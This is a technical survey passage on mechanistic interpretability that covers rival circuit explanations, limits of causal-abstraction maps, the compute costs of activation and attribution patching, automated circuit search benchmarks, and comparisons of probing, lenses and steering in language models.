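The function "exclusive or" (XOR) outputs 1 if exactly one of its inputs, A and B, is 1. Suppose a network computes it with four hidden units. It adds the first three, subtracts twice the fourth, and answers 1 if the total is above 0.5:

| A | B | max(0, A − B) | max(0, B − A) | A + B | max(0, A + B − 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
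| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If we keep only the first two units or only the last two, the totals become 0, 1, 1 and 0 and every answer is still right, so both circuits are perfectly faithful. But the first two units compute "A without B, or B without A", while the last two compute "at least one, but not both".

Another test shows that neither explanation is complete. When A is 1 and B is 0, setting the first unit to zero lowers the total from 2 to 1, so the answer stays 1. If the first two units alone produced the answer, it would change to 0.

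Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations of a network they had trained to compute XOR, which had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They enumerated its circuits and found 85 that made no errors. For each of these, they found an average of 536 ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates that fit the activations at every step, or 45,543 in total. For example, a neuron that outputs 0, 1 or 2 when none, one or both of its inputs are on can be interpreted as OR if we count 1 and 2 as true, or as AND if we count only 2 as true, provided that the gates assigned to later neurons still fit.

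They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could hold the algorithms' variables. Both algorithms passed the interchange test perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

These totals overstate the number of distinct explanations, because two of the circuits may differ by a single connection, and the same algorithm is counted again for each different set of neurons it fits. But however we count them, the explanations still differ on which algorithm the network uses.

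The median number of circuit interpretations also rose from 38 to about 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of interpretations, at least up to four functions. Language models learn far more than four tasks, so they might have fewer rival explanations than expected from their size, but nobody can enumerate their circuits to check.

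### A map that fits any algorithm to any network

These interchange tests matched variables to groups of neurons. Methods such as DAS first transform the activations, and a more flexible transformation, or map, gives an algorithm more ways to pass. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if there is no limit on the map, every algorithm for a task passes perfectly on every network that meets five conditions:

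1. It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with texts.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

For the IOI algorithm that stores the order of the names, for example, the map splits each activation into the order and everything else, and the second part can identify the exact sentence. When we replace the order with that of another sentence, we get a combination that no real sentence produces. We can therefore design the map to convert this combination back into any unused activation, including one that makes the model output the name the algorithm predicts, so the test passes because of how we designed the map.

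A probe that is too powerful has a similar flaw, since it can compute the property itself. Condition 2 is also the main assumption in Pimentel and colleagues' proof about what probes can recover. An unrestricted map goes further than a probe, because it also picks an activation that produces the desired output. Researchers who use interventions therefore still have to decide how much computation their tools may do.

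The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues tested this on the IOI task by training invertible neural networks as maps for Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The maps reached almost perfect interchange accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. They also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task, though less accurately.

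In the largest model, a map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every stage of training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and linear maps came close only once training was complete. The simplest map that works may therefore provide information about the model, much as a short description length does for a probe. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how simple the map must be.

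### Allowing only linear maps

The most common safeguard is to permit only linear maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) partly justify this in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They argue that an explanation is more likely to hold for new inputs if it uses the network's own way of storing information, and that linear maps may be a reasonable guide to that. However, a small recurrent network is known to store sequences in a nonlinear form, which a linear map would miss. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model.

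*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear maps can also create false successes. Suppose activations have two entries. The first, g, is 1 for a feminine subject and −1 for a masculine one. The second, n, makes the model continue with "are" when positive and "is" when negative. "The woman" gives (1, −1) and "the man" gives (−1, −1).

A linear map can recode (g, n) as (g, g − n), so that "the woman" becomes (1, 2) and "the man" becomes (−1, 0). Inserting the first entry from "the woman" into "the man" gives (1, 0). This converts back to g = 1 and n = 1, and the model continues with "are". Gender appears to control the verb's number, although the model never uses gender for that.

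This case differs from the misleading directions that combine a disconnected part with a dormant one, because both entries here can affect the model's behavior. The patched activation (1, 1) is the same as the one for "the women", so checking whether it looks natural would not reveal the problem.

Sutter and colleagues proved that a linear map of this kind exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output, even if the two directions are unrelated. They then trained maps that made gender control verb number in Pythia 1B. These maps were only slightly more flexible than the rotations DAS normally uses. Rotations had a weaker effect, but a second proof covers them under stricter conditions.

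A false success can also support a hypothesis more plausible than gender determining verb number. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same kind of map picked out a variable that seemed to record whether an addition carries a one. Giving "27 and 64", which carries, the variable's value from "18 and 11", which doesn't, should change the answer from 91 to 81, and such swaps usually had the predicted effect. But the variable combined two nearly perpendicular directions, one that separated sums with a carry from those without and another that changed the answer by ten. Removing both directions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, although self-repair could be hiding a larger role. However, Sutter and colleagues could also train maps that used the carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which has nothing to do with carrying.

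### Requiring predictions about new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem about unrestricted maps. In their view, a network implements any algorithm that such a map can align with it, but this minimal kind of implementation need not explain anything. A good explanation should predict what the network will do in new situations. They cite Huang and colleagues, who found that variables identified with linear maps helped predict how a model would perform on altered versions of a task.

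This requirement exposes some of the false alignments on IOI. The nonlinear map's accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that were absent from the training sentences. New sentences with familiar names had not revealed this failure, so testing on held-out examples, the usual practice, is too weak unless the new inputs differ in a way that matters to the algorithm.

The gender explanation would probably pass a test on new nouns, because the map works for any noun whose gender and number the model stores in the same way. But the explanation also predicts "the woman are", which the model does not ordinarily produce. Checking ordinary behaviour cannot rule out the carry variable, because the model already adds correctly. Plotting where ordinary prompts lie relative to the regions that produce each output is more useful. For real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural prompts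 lay in the regions for singular and plural verbs. In the two false cases, the difference between the prompts was not aligned with the difference between the outputs.

### Accepting more than one explanation

Perhaps we shouldn't expect a unique explanation. Two descriptions at different levels of detail can both be right. For example, a program that trains a network with Adam is also using stochastic gradient descent, because Adam is a specific version of it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows several valid maps even between the same detailed model and the same simplified one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions. If researchers only want to predict or control behaviour, an explanation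 that lets them do so may be good enough.

This reply works when the rival explanations make the same predictions about everything the researchers plan to do. The two accounts of the XOR network predict the same outputs for all four inputs, but different effects from changing the network. An engineer who believed that only the first two units produced the behaviour might delete them to disable it, but the network would still give the same answers.

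## Measurements of what intervention experiments cost

Every intervention requires another run of the model, so the compute an experiment takes depends on how many changes the researchers test. But they can apply a probe or a lens to thousands of activations from a single run.

### Counting the runs

Patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads once takes 144 forward passes per prompt pair, plus two to record the clean and counterfactual activations. The table shows how the number of patching passes grows when we patch smaller parts or combinations, and excludes the two recording passes.

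| What we patch | Patches per prompt pair | Passes for 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Each head in GPT-2 small | 144 | 144,000 |
| Each pair of heads in GPT-2 small | 10,296 | 10.3 million |
| Each connection in GPT-2 small | 32,923 | 32.9 million |
| Each layer and position, 80 layers and 1,000 tokens | 80,000 | 80 million |
| Each neuron and position, Chinchilla 70B and 1,024 tokens | 2.7 billion | 2.7 trillion |

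*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) gives the count of connections, and *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives the count of neurons. For a single prompt pair, the sweep over neurons would make Chinchilla process about 2.8 trillion tokens, roughly twice as many as DeepMind used to train it. Researchers can reuse the outputs of the layers before each patch, but this only halves the computation on average.

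### Data, access and labour

Someone also has to write the prompt pairs, and small differences in wording change what an experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with IOI. If the clean prompt has the names in the order "John, Mary, John", the answer is "Mary", the second name. The counterfactual order "John, Mary, Mary" changes both the answer and its position. The order "Mary, John, Mary" changes the answer but keeps it second, so patching a head that carries only the position has no effect. They recommend narrow changes for exploring a model and a much wider range of prompts for confirming a circuit, so a full study needs both.

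The answer should also be a single token. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, checked that every name in its IOI prompts was one token in all its models. It left Gemma and Qwen out of the arithmetic task because those models split numbers into digits. The model must also be able to do the task. GPT-2 small answered only 6% of the benchmark's simplest multiple-choice questions correctly, so there is little behaviour to explain on that task.

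Patching requires access to a model's activations. Outside researchers can therefore patch models with published weights, but not models that a company offers only through an ordinary chat interface or API.

Interpreting the results takes human work too. Conmy and colleagues divide a circuit study into three steps. Researchers choose a behaviour, a dataset and a measure of success; they decide which parts of the model to treat as units; and they patch repeatedly to remove the units that the behaviour does not depend on. Their software automates only the last step, and someone still has to work out what the remaining components do. Barez and colleagues list six research directions in the field, one of which is to hand more of this work to AI systems, and they propose guardrails for doing so.

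### Why long answers fit badly

In IOI, one forward pass gives the scores of both names. Suppose we want to know which heads make a model give biased medical advice in a 700-token answer. No single token measures the bias, because the model could express it in many ways. We would have to let each patched model write its answer and then have a person or another model grade it. Patching each of 144 heads in turn would mean generating about 100,000 tokens for one prompt. If the model chooses its words partly at random, we would also need several answers per patch to distinguish the patch's effect from chance.

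Token positions also stop matching once two answers differ by a word. The 50th token of one may have no counterpart in the other, so it is unclear which activation to patch into which position.

Researchers can test patches without generating text by giving the model a fixed answer and measuring how probable that answer is under each patch. But if the answer is a piece of biased advice, a patch could make that exact wording unlikely and still leave the model's advice just as biased.

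### Estimating every effect at once

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates the effect of each patch from the slope of the output. For a component with activation a, the estimate is

estimated effect = (a_counterfactual − a_clean) · ∂L/∂a

L is the output measure, such as the logit difference, and ∂L/∂a describes how L responds to a tiny change in a during the clean run. If a is a single number that would fall from 3 to 1, and the slope ∂L/∂a is 0.5, the estimate is (1 − 3) × 0.5 = −1.

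Two forward passes, one for each prompt, give the activations. One backward pass gives the slopes for every component, so the number of passes is the same for 144 heads as for 2.7 billion neurons.

The estimate is exact only if L changes linearly between the two activations. Suppose a head's attention to "Mary" is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s measures how well the key for "Mary" matches the head's query. In the clean run s is 10, so the attention is 0.99995 and its slope with respect to s is 0.000045. In the counterfactual run s is −10, and patching in that value lowers the attention by 0.9999. The estimate is (−10 − 10) × 0.000045, or −0.0009, about a thousandth of the true effect.

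Kramár and colleagues found many misses of this kind in Pythia 12B, mainly among queries and keys, the vectors a head uses to compute its attention. Their remedy is to recompute the attention exactly and use the slope only for the rest of the model. This adds less compute than two forward passes.

Kramár and colleagues also describe errors from effects that nearly cancel. If a neuron raises L by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, its total effect is 1. An estimate that overstates the indirect part by 10% gives 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the right value. To reduce this error, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. The extra passes helped most on single prompt pairs. Averaging over many pairs already removes much of the error, because the cancellation usually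 differs from prompt to prompt.

The choice of L can also make the method fail completely. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that the KL divergence from the clean output is at its minimum, zero, in the clean run. Its slope there is therefore zero, which makes every estimate zero when L is this divergence.

Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates as a filter and then patching the highest-ranked components exactly. This reveals which of those components were ranked too high, but not which important components were ranked too low. To look for missed components, researchers can patch random groups of the remaining ones and calculate how large a missed effect could still be. In tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components with less computation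 than any other shortcut they tried. They tested how well the methods ranked components, not how accurately they estimated effect sizes, and used few prompt pairs because the true effects took a lot of compute to calculate.

Syed and colleagues compared the sizes of estimated effects with those measured by exact patching in a four-layer model that completes Python documentation. The estimates correlated only weakly with the measured effects (R² = 0.27) and were typically about twice as large.

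### Automated circuit search

ACDC, a program by Conmy and colleagues, tests connections one at a time, starting at the output and working backward. At each connection it substitutes the counterfactual activation, and if the output distribution changes by less than a chosen threshold, it removes the connection permanently.

On IOI, a run with 50 examples from one template took 8 minutes on an A100 GPU. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the connections sometimes took several hours. The short run found nine heads, all in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had described, but it missed the negative name movers. A lower threshold recovered them along with many heads outside the known circuit. When the search maximised the logit difference, it missed the negative name movers at every threshold, because these heads lower the right name's score and removing them raises the logit difference.

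Because ACDC never restores a connection it has removed, its result can depend on the order in which it tests connections. If two connections feed an OR gate, ACDC removes the one it tests first and then keeps the other.

Syed and colleagues replaced ACDC's search with attribution patching of connections, keeping those with the largest estimated effects. Although the estimated effect sizes were inaccurate, this recovered circuits from earlier studies better than ACDC on two of three tasks. They suggest using it to discard most connections, then running ACDC on the rest. They judged success by agreement with circuits that people had found by hand, which may contain mistakes.

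Integrated gradients make the estimate more accurate by averaging the slope at several points between the two activations. In the attention example, the slopes at s = −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8 average 0.057. Multiplying this average by −20 gives −1.14, close to the true effect of −0.9999. A common version changes the input vectors from those of one prompt to those of the other in five steps, and the model computes everything else. Another version changes the activations of each layer separately. It takes more computation, and the amount also grows with the number of layers.

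### Benchmark results

*MIB* compares these methods by building circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of a model's connections. The score is the average distance between the circuit's faithfulness and 100%, so 0 is best. All the methods below use counterfactual activations:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen2.5 0.5B | IOI, Llama 3.1 8B | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
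| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Trained mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The benchmark excluded methods that would take more than a week to run, which ruled out exact patching of connections in the larger models. The trained mask, which has a learned weight for every connection, needed more memory than an 80-gigabyte processor has.

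Exact patching did worse than its approximations on Qwen, partly because it ran so slowly that the researchers had to use fewer examples. It also measures each connection separately, so it misses interactions between them.

The low scores on IOI are little evidence about small circuits. The score is an average over circuit sizes, weighted by the share of connections each range of sizes covers, so circuits with less than 1% of the connections account for less than 1% of it. A method could find useless circuits at those sizes and worsen its score by only about 0.01. Yet these are the circuits people have some chance of interpreting. For example, the circuit ACDC found for the task about years had 68 connections, about 0.2% of those in GPT-2 small.

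Researchers have since tried to improve on these baselines, including in a competition based on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well. Explaining the answer to a single question is harder. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that integrated gradients, even with 1,000 steps (200 times the usual number), still gave suboptimal circuits for individual astronomy questions.

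One search may not be enough either. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on a copying task in five Pythia models, using five kinds of input and three runs for each, to produce 75 circuits. Repeated runs kept different connections, although the circuits did the same job. Makou and colleagues suggest keeping the connections that appear in most runs, which multiplies the compute needed for a search by the number of repeats. They also found that circuits were up to 85 percentage points more accurate when tested with a common shortcut, which keeps all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit.

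*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) gives an idea of how much computing time current experiments allow. It runs four automated methods with 30 random seeds each, on 100 prompts at a time, and stops any run after 30 minutes, so a single task can take up to 60 hours of computing.

### The largest models

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, searched for circuits in CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million connections. Testing each connection once on 100 prompts would take 388 million passes through the model. Instead, they trained a mask on all the connections together, with a penalty for keeping too many, and spread the work over several processors. The mask takes extra memory because the model must store each component's output separately instead of adding it to the residual stream.

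Researchers found two circuits for evaluating logical expressions, one for prompts with instructions and one for prompts with worked examples. Each matched the full model's performance using less than 0.04% of the model's connections. That still leaves up to about 1,500 connections to interpret in each circuit.

Researchers have intervened on larger models by testing fewer changes. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues patched components of Chinchilla 70B to study how it answers multiple-choice questions. In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues removed individual directions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which may be larger, though Anthropic has not published its size. Removing a direction takes about one extra run per prompt, however many components the model has. Finding the direction takes extra computation, but often only once per model, as with fitting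 a Jacobian lens. Model size therefore limits exhaustive searches much more than it limits tests of a specific hypothesis.

### Searching over sets of components

Some intervention experiments would take too long to run even on GPT-2 small. Because components interact, finding the smallest set of heads that produces a behaviour could require testing every subset of the model's 144 heads. There are 2^144 subsets, or about 2 × 10^43. A computer that ran a billion passes per second would need about 7 × 10^26 years to test them all on one prompt pair.

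The same obstacle prevents researchers from listing all the circuits that explain a behaviour equally well, or from finding every group of components that can replace another. Attribution patching doesn't help, because it estimates the effect of each component with all the others in their clean state. A trained mask takes combinations into account, but it yields only one good circuit and doesn't rule out a smaller or quite different one.

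Claims that a circuit is complete are therefore easier to refute than to confirm. A single set of heads was enough to show that the circuit Wang and colleagues found was incomplete, but a search that found no such set could have missed one.

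## Studies that use several tools on the same model

To save compute, researchers often examine a model with a probe or vocabulary projection first, then intervene only on what they found. If the intervention has the expected effect, the two results support each other. Otherwise, either a tool has failed or the tools have measured different things.

### A board inside an Othello model

In the board game Othello, players place pieces on an 8 × 8 grid and flip any opposing pieces they trap. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, without the board or the rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the model has 25 million parameters and that over 99% of its moves are legal.

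Probes recovered the whole board from the model's activations. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, these probes were nonlinear, so they might have computed the board themselves. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations to match a board with one piece flipped, and the model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. If only the probes had computed the board, there would be no reason to expect this result.

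Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a linear probe is enough if the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Suppose one entry of an activation is 1 if a square holds a piece belonging to the player about to move and −1 if it holds an opponent's piece. Another entry is 1 if Black moves next and −1 if White does. A linear probe for "mine" needs only the first entry. The piece is black when the two entries have the same sign, and no linear probe can detect that. Linear probes for colour failed because of the choice of labels, so their failure was not evidence that the model lacked a representation of the board.

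The edits are less precise than this account suggests. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that editing one layer had an effect but editing several worked better, probably because the model builds and uses the board over many layers. In *MetaOthello* (2026), which trains models on several sets of rules, editing the board under one set of rules with a probe for another worked almost as well as using the matching probe, although the two probes' weights were only moderately similar. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the probe has found exactly the direction the model uses.

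Some edited boards could never occur in a game. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) reports that this made little difference to whether edits worked in standard Othello. In two variants without flipping, changing a single piece always produces an impossible board, and all the failed edits were single-piece changes. Swapping the colours of a black piece and a white piece can produce a possible board. With such swaps, one editing method worked about as well in one of the variants as in standard Othello, but two others still failed, so impossible boards explain only some of the failures.

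### Exchanging concepts in the middle of a question

The Jacobian lens and interventions also agree on many questions that take two steps. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in Claude's middle layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an intervention that swapped the strengths of the lens directions for "spider" and "ant" and left the rest of each activation unchanged. For example, if the two directions were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the activation (3, 0.5, 2) would become (0.5, 3, 2). The swap changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

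On 50 such questions, the exchange produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Exchanging intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the model than exchanging answers. This suggests that the "ant" direction did not work only because it partly resembles the direction for "6", since exchanging the animals and exchanging the numbers should then take effect at the same depth.

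The researchers also tested directions they had found without the lens. They averaged activations over other prompts that imply the same intermediate concept, then subtracted the average over all concepts. A combination of 25 lens directions captured only 10% to 15% of the variance of these mean-difference vectors. Yet exchanging only that part gave the predicted answer on 61% of 90 questions, about the same as exchanging the original lens directions (60%). Exchanging the remainder succeeded on 28%, which fell to 6% when they held the relevant lens directions at their normal strengths. The effect is therefore not an artefact of how they fitted the lens, although choosing 25 directions allows much more flexibility than reading one word.

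Even within this study, a correct reading did not always predict the effect of an intervention. When Claude read a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in four tasks. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the answer to "name a famous author in this language" from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote in Spanish. In another test, the model continued a text with line breaks in roughly the right places, but the lens showed no line lengths, so the model must have tracked the length in a form that the lens misses.

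### The best direction for reading and the best for steering

Researchers often reuse a probe's direction for steering. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested whether the direction that best detects a concept also works best for steering.

They started with the mean difference Δμ, the average activation of texts with the concept minus the average of texts without it. They also measured the within-class covariance Σ_W, which records how activations vary together among texts of the same class. From these they computed a range of directions:

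w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

I is the identity matrix, and each direction has length 1. A small λ gives a probe that corrects for variation within the classes, and a very large λ gives the mean difference.

Here is an example with four reviews, where the second entry of the activation depends only on length:

| Review | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, long | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
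| Positive, short | (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 |
| Negative, long | (1, 2) | 1 | −1 |
| Negative, short | (−3, −2) | −3 | −1 |

The class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the mean difference points along (1, 0). This direction gives the short positive review a lower score than the long negative one, because length also affects the first entry. Subtracting the second entry from the first cancels the effect of length and separates the classes perfectly. The formula gives this solution, the direction (1, −1), when λ is near 0. It gives (2, −1) when λ = 4 and (1, 0) when λ is very large.

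If later layers use only the first entry, a push of length 1 along (1, 0) changes that entry by 1. The same push along the probe's direction, (1, −1), changes it by only 0.71 and also alters the second entry, which records length. But if later layers subtract the second entry from the first, as the probe does, the probe's direction has the larger effect, 1.41 compared with 1. Covariance therefore explains how the best directions can differ, but an experiment is needed to determine which one steers a particular model better.

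Sadeghi and Becker tested directions for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. Stronger steering changes the output more but also disturbs unrelated text, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on 200 neutral sentences by the same small amount. The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. These probes had λ close to τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. The table gives the steering effects, with the effect of the mean difference set to 1.

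| Concept | Model | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 |

An excellent probe for truthfulness can be a poor steering direction. In the sentiment experiments, the probes were given up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24. Those results looked more favourable to probes than the truthfulness results, but when the probes and prompts used the same text, the direction at λ = τ had only 22% to 54% of the effect of the mean difference. The advantage of intermediate directions also disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

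Sadeghi and Becker repeated the tests at ten depths to see whether the main result depended on the layer. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probing directions were, although the ranges for steering and probing overlapped in four of those 59. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where steering along the mean difference had almost no effect.

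They also predicted the steering effects by assuming that only the component of a push along the difference between class means has an effect. This correctly predicted which directions would steer best in all six main cases, but it underestimated many of the effects. In these models, later layers apparently do not correct for within-class variation the way a good probe does. The directions tested were computed from the formula, so a probe trained by gradient descent could behave differently.

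### Errors that a probe can detect but steering can't correct

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to use a probe's signal to correct Llama 3.1 8B's answers to medical exam questions. Liu targeted "overthinking", the paper's term for errors where the model answers a question correctly in at least six of ten attempts but reaches a wrong answer in a long response.

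A probe only weakly separated overthinking from other errors. Its accuracy was 71.6%, while always choosing the more common class would have scored 66.7%. The abstract gives 71.6% as the balanced accuracy, which weights both classes equally, but the body of the paper gives a balanced accuracy of 62.3%, where chance is 50%.

Liu then tried 29 versions of linear steering on up to 1,273 questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. Steering along directions chosen for each type of error changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95% interval −2.8 to 2.4). Steering changed between 38% and 56% of the answers in the three conditions that Liu checked, so it was not simply too weak. Steering every question from incorrect toward correct, along the direction shared by all types of error, lowered accuracy by 12.1 points.

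Liu argues that the overthinking signal shares directions with computations the model needs, because removing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions raised it by an average of 0.3 points. The abstract calls the removal method LEACE, but Liu did not run the full LEACE method. A variant that corrected for within-class variation lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

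Another possible explanation is that the signal is partly a consequence of reasoning that has already gone wrong, so changing it might not correct the reasoning. The probe read the last token of a finished response, whereas a probe at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, was only 54.4% accurate, close to chance. However, a small network that learned a nonlinear change to the activations did raise the model's accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers but making 104 correct ones wrong.

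A fixed direction can also fail because it is too crude. *Located but Not Releasable* (Xun, 2026) studies a 25.7-million-parameter model that answers questions about cause and effect but often follows a misleading correlation. Removing the misleading evidence from a prompt changes the model's answers. On 48 suitable problems, transplanting activations from a run without that evidence into two middle layers reproduced 89% of the change on average.

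Xun then averaged the difference between the two runs over token positions and added it as a direction at the same site. The model's constant bias toward the misleading answer fell from 0.382 to 0.264, still far above the target of 0.08 Xun had set in advance. Computing a separate direction for each problem hardly helped. The averaged direction lost the differences between positions that the transplant had preserved. Patching had identified an effective site, but this did not show that a single direction there could produce the whole effect.

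### Steering that the logit lens doesn't reveal

A function vector is a direction that makes a model perform a task without examples. To make one for naming capitals, researchers average the activations at the end of prompts that contain worked examples ("France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo") and subtract the average for prompts without examples. They add the result to the activation at the end of a new prompt.

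*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared steering by function vectors with the logit lens on 12 tasks in six models. Steering counted as successful if more than 10% of the answers were right. The lens counted as successful if, at its best layer, it placed the right token in its top ten more than 10% of the time. Both succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering alone in ten, the lens alone in three, and neither in one. The three cases where only the lens succeeded contradict the paper's claim that steering matched or beat the lens in every case.

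The largest difference for capitals was in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where steering was 88.0% accurate but the capital was in the lens's top ten tokens at most 5.6% of the time. Nadaf applied the lens to runs without steering. At the last layer, a logit lens reading is the model's own next-token prediction, so the low score there shows that the model was not about to output the capital, rather than that the lens failed to detect it.

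Nadaf also applied the lens to the activations after adding the function vector, and the score for capitals still reached only 7.8%. The different scoring rules probably explain much of the gap between the steering and lens results. Steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens, while the lens had to show one particular token at one position. If the steered model wrote "the city of Lima", steering would succeed and the lens would fail.

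A stronger decoder, a probe with a hidden layer, succeeded in five of the ten cases where only steering had worked, even after Nadaf subtracted its accuracy on random labels. Nadaf concludes that no decoder tested could find the information in the other five, but three of those involved predicting an object's colour. Few colours are common, so a probe can put the right one in its top ten while ignoring the object. The probe trained on random labels scored 0.88 to 0.99 on this task, so subtracting its score left little room to detect real information about colours.

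The evidence is firmer that the vectors themselves do not point toward answers. Even vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy projected to unrelated word fragments. A vector that makes the model give the plural of any noun can't favour one particular plural. Like the S-Inhibition heads' signal on IOI, it affects what later layers do, and no vocabulary token corresponds to that effect. It would therefore be a mistake to reject a function vector because its projection looks meaningless.

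### Locating a fact and editing it

Researchers use causal tracing, the noise-based patching that Zhang and Nanda tested on factual prompts, to find where a model stores facts. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the strength of the tracing effect at a layer, meaning how well patching there restores the right answer, barely predicted whether editing the fact at that layer would succeed. Liu cites this as an early example of the difference between observing a model and intervening on it.

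The tracing and editing results may be compatible because an edit can outweigh the stored fact without changing it. Suppose layer 6 adds 3 to the score of "Paris" and layer 15 normally adds nothing. Tracing will identify layer 6, but an edit that makes layer 15 add 5 to "Rome" will change the answer. Both experiments are then correct, because tracing shows where the information usually comes from, while editing shows where new information can be added.

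*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* offers the more specific explanation that an edit can act through a direction ordinary inputs leave dormant. The tracing map may also be partly wrong, since its peak almost disappeared when Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with a similar name instead of adding noise. If tracing with replaced names predicted edits much better, the noise would explain the mismatch. Otherwise, the explanation that edits outweigh or bypass the stored fact would look stronger.

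### Putting the tools in one framework

These studies all compare different tasks, so they can't show which tool is best overall. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, put probes, the logit lens, the tuned lens and sparse autoencoders through the same steps:

1. Convert an activation into scores for readable features, such as words or the output of a probe.
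2. Raise the score of one feature.
3. Convert the scores back into an activation, and let the model continue.

The lenses had no built-in way to perform step 3, so Bhalla and colleagues used an approximate inverse of the unembedding matrix. For probes, they added the probe's direction directly to the activation. They tested four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 8B, on 210 open-ended prompts and ten topics, including coffee, chess and San Francisco. They measured how often the output mentioned the topic and how coherent it remained.

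The lenses steered the model's text towards a topic better than probes and sparse autoencoders did. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that probes had learned features that merely accompany a topic, and that many autoencoder features had inaccurate labels. The choice of topics also favoured the lenses, since each lens direction belongs to a word and the test counted references to particular words or phrases, so the ranking might not hold for a property such as honesty. Changing activations often made the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better.

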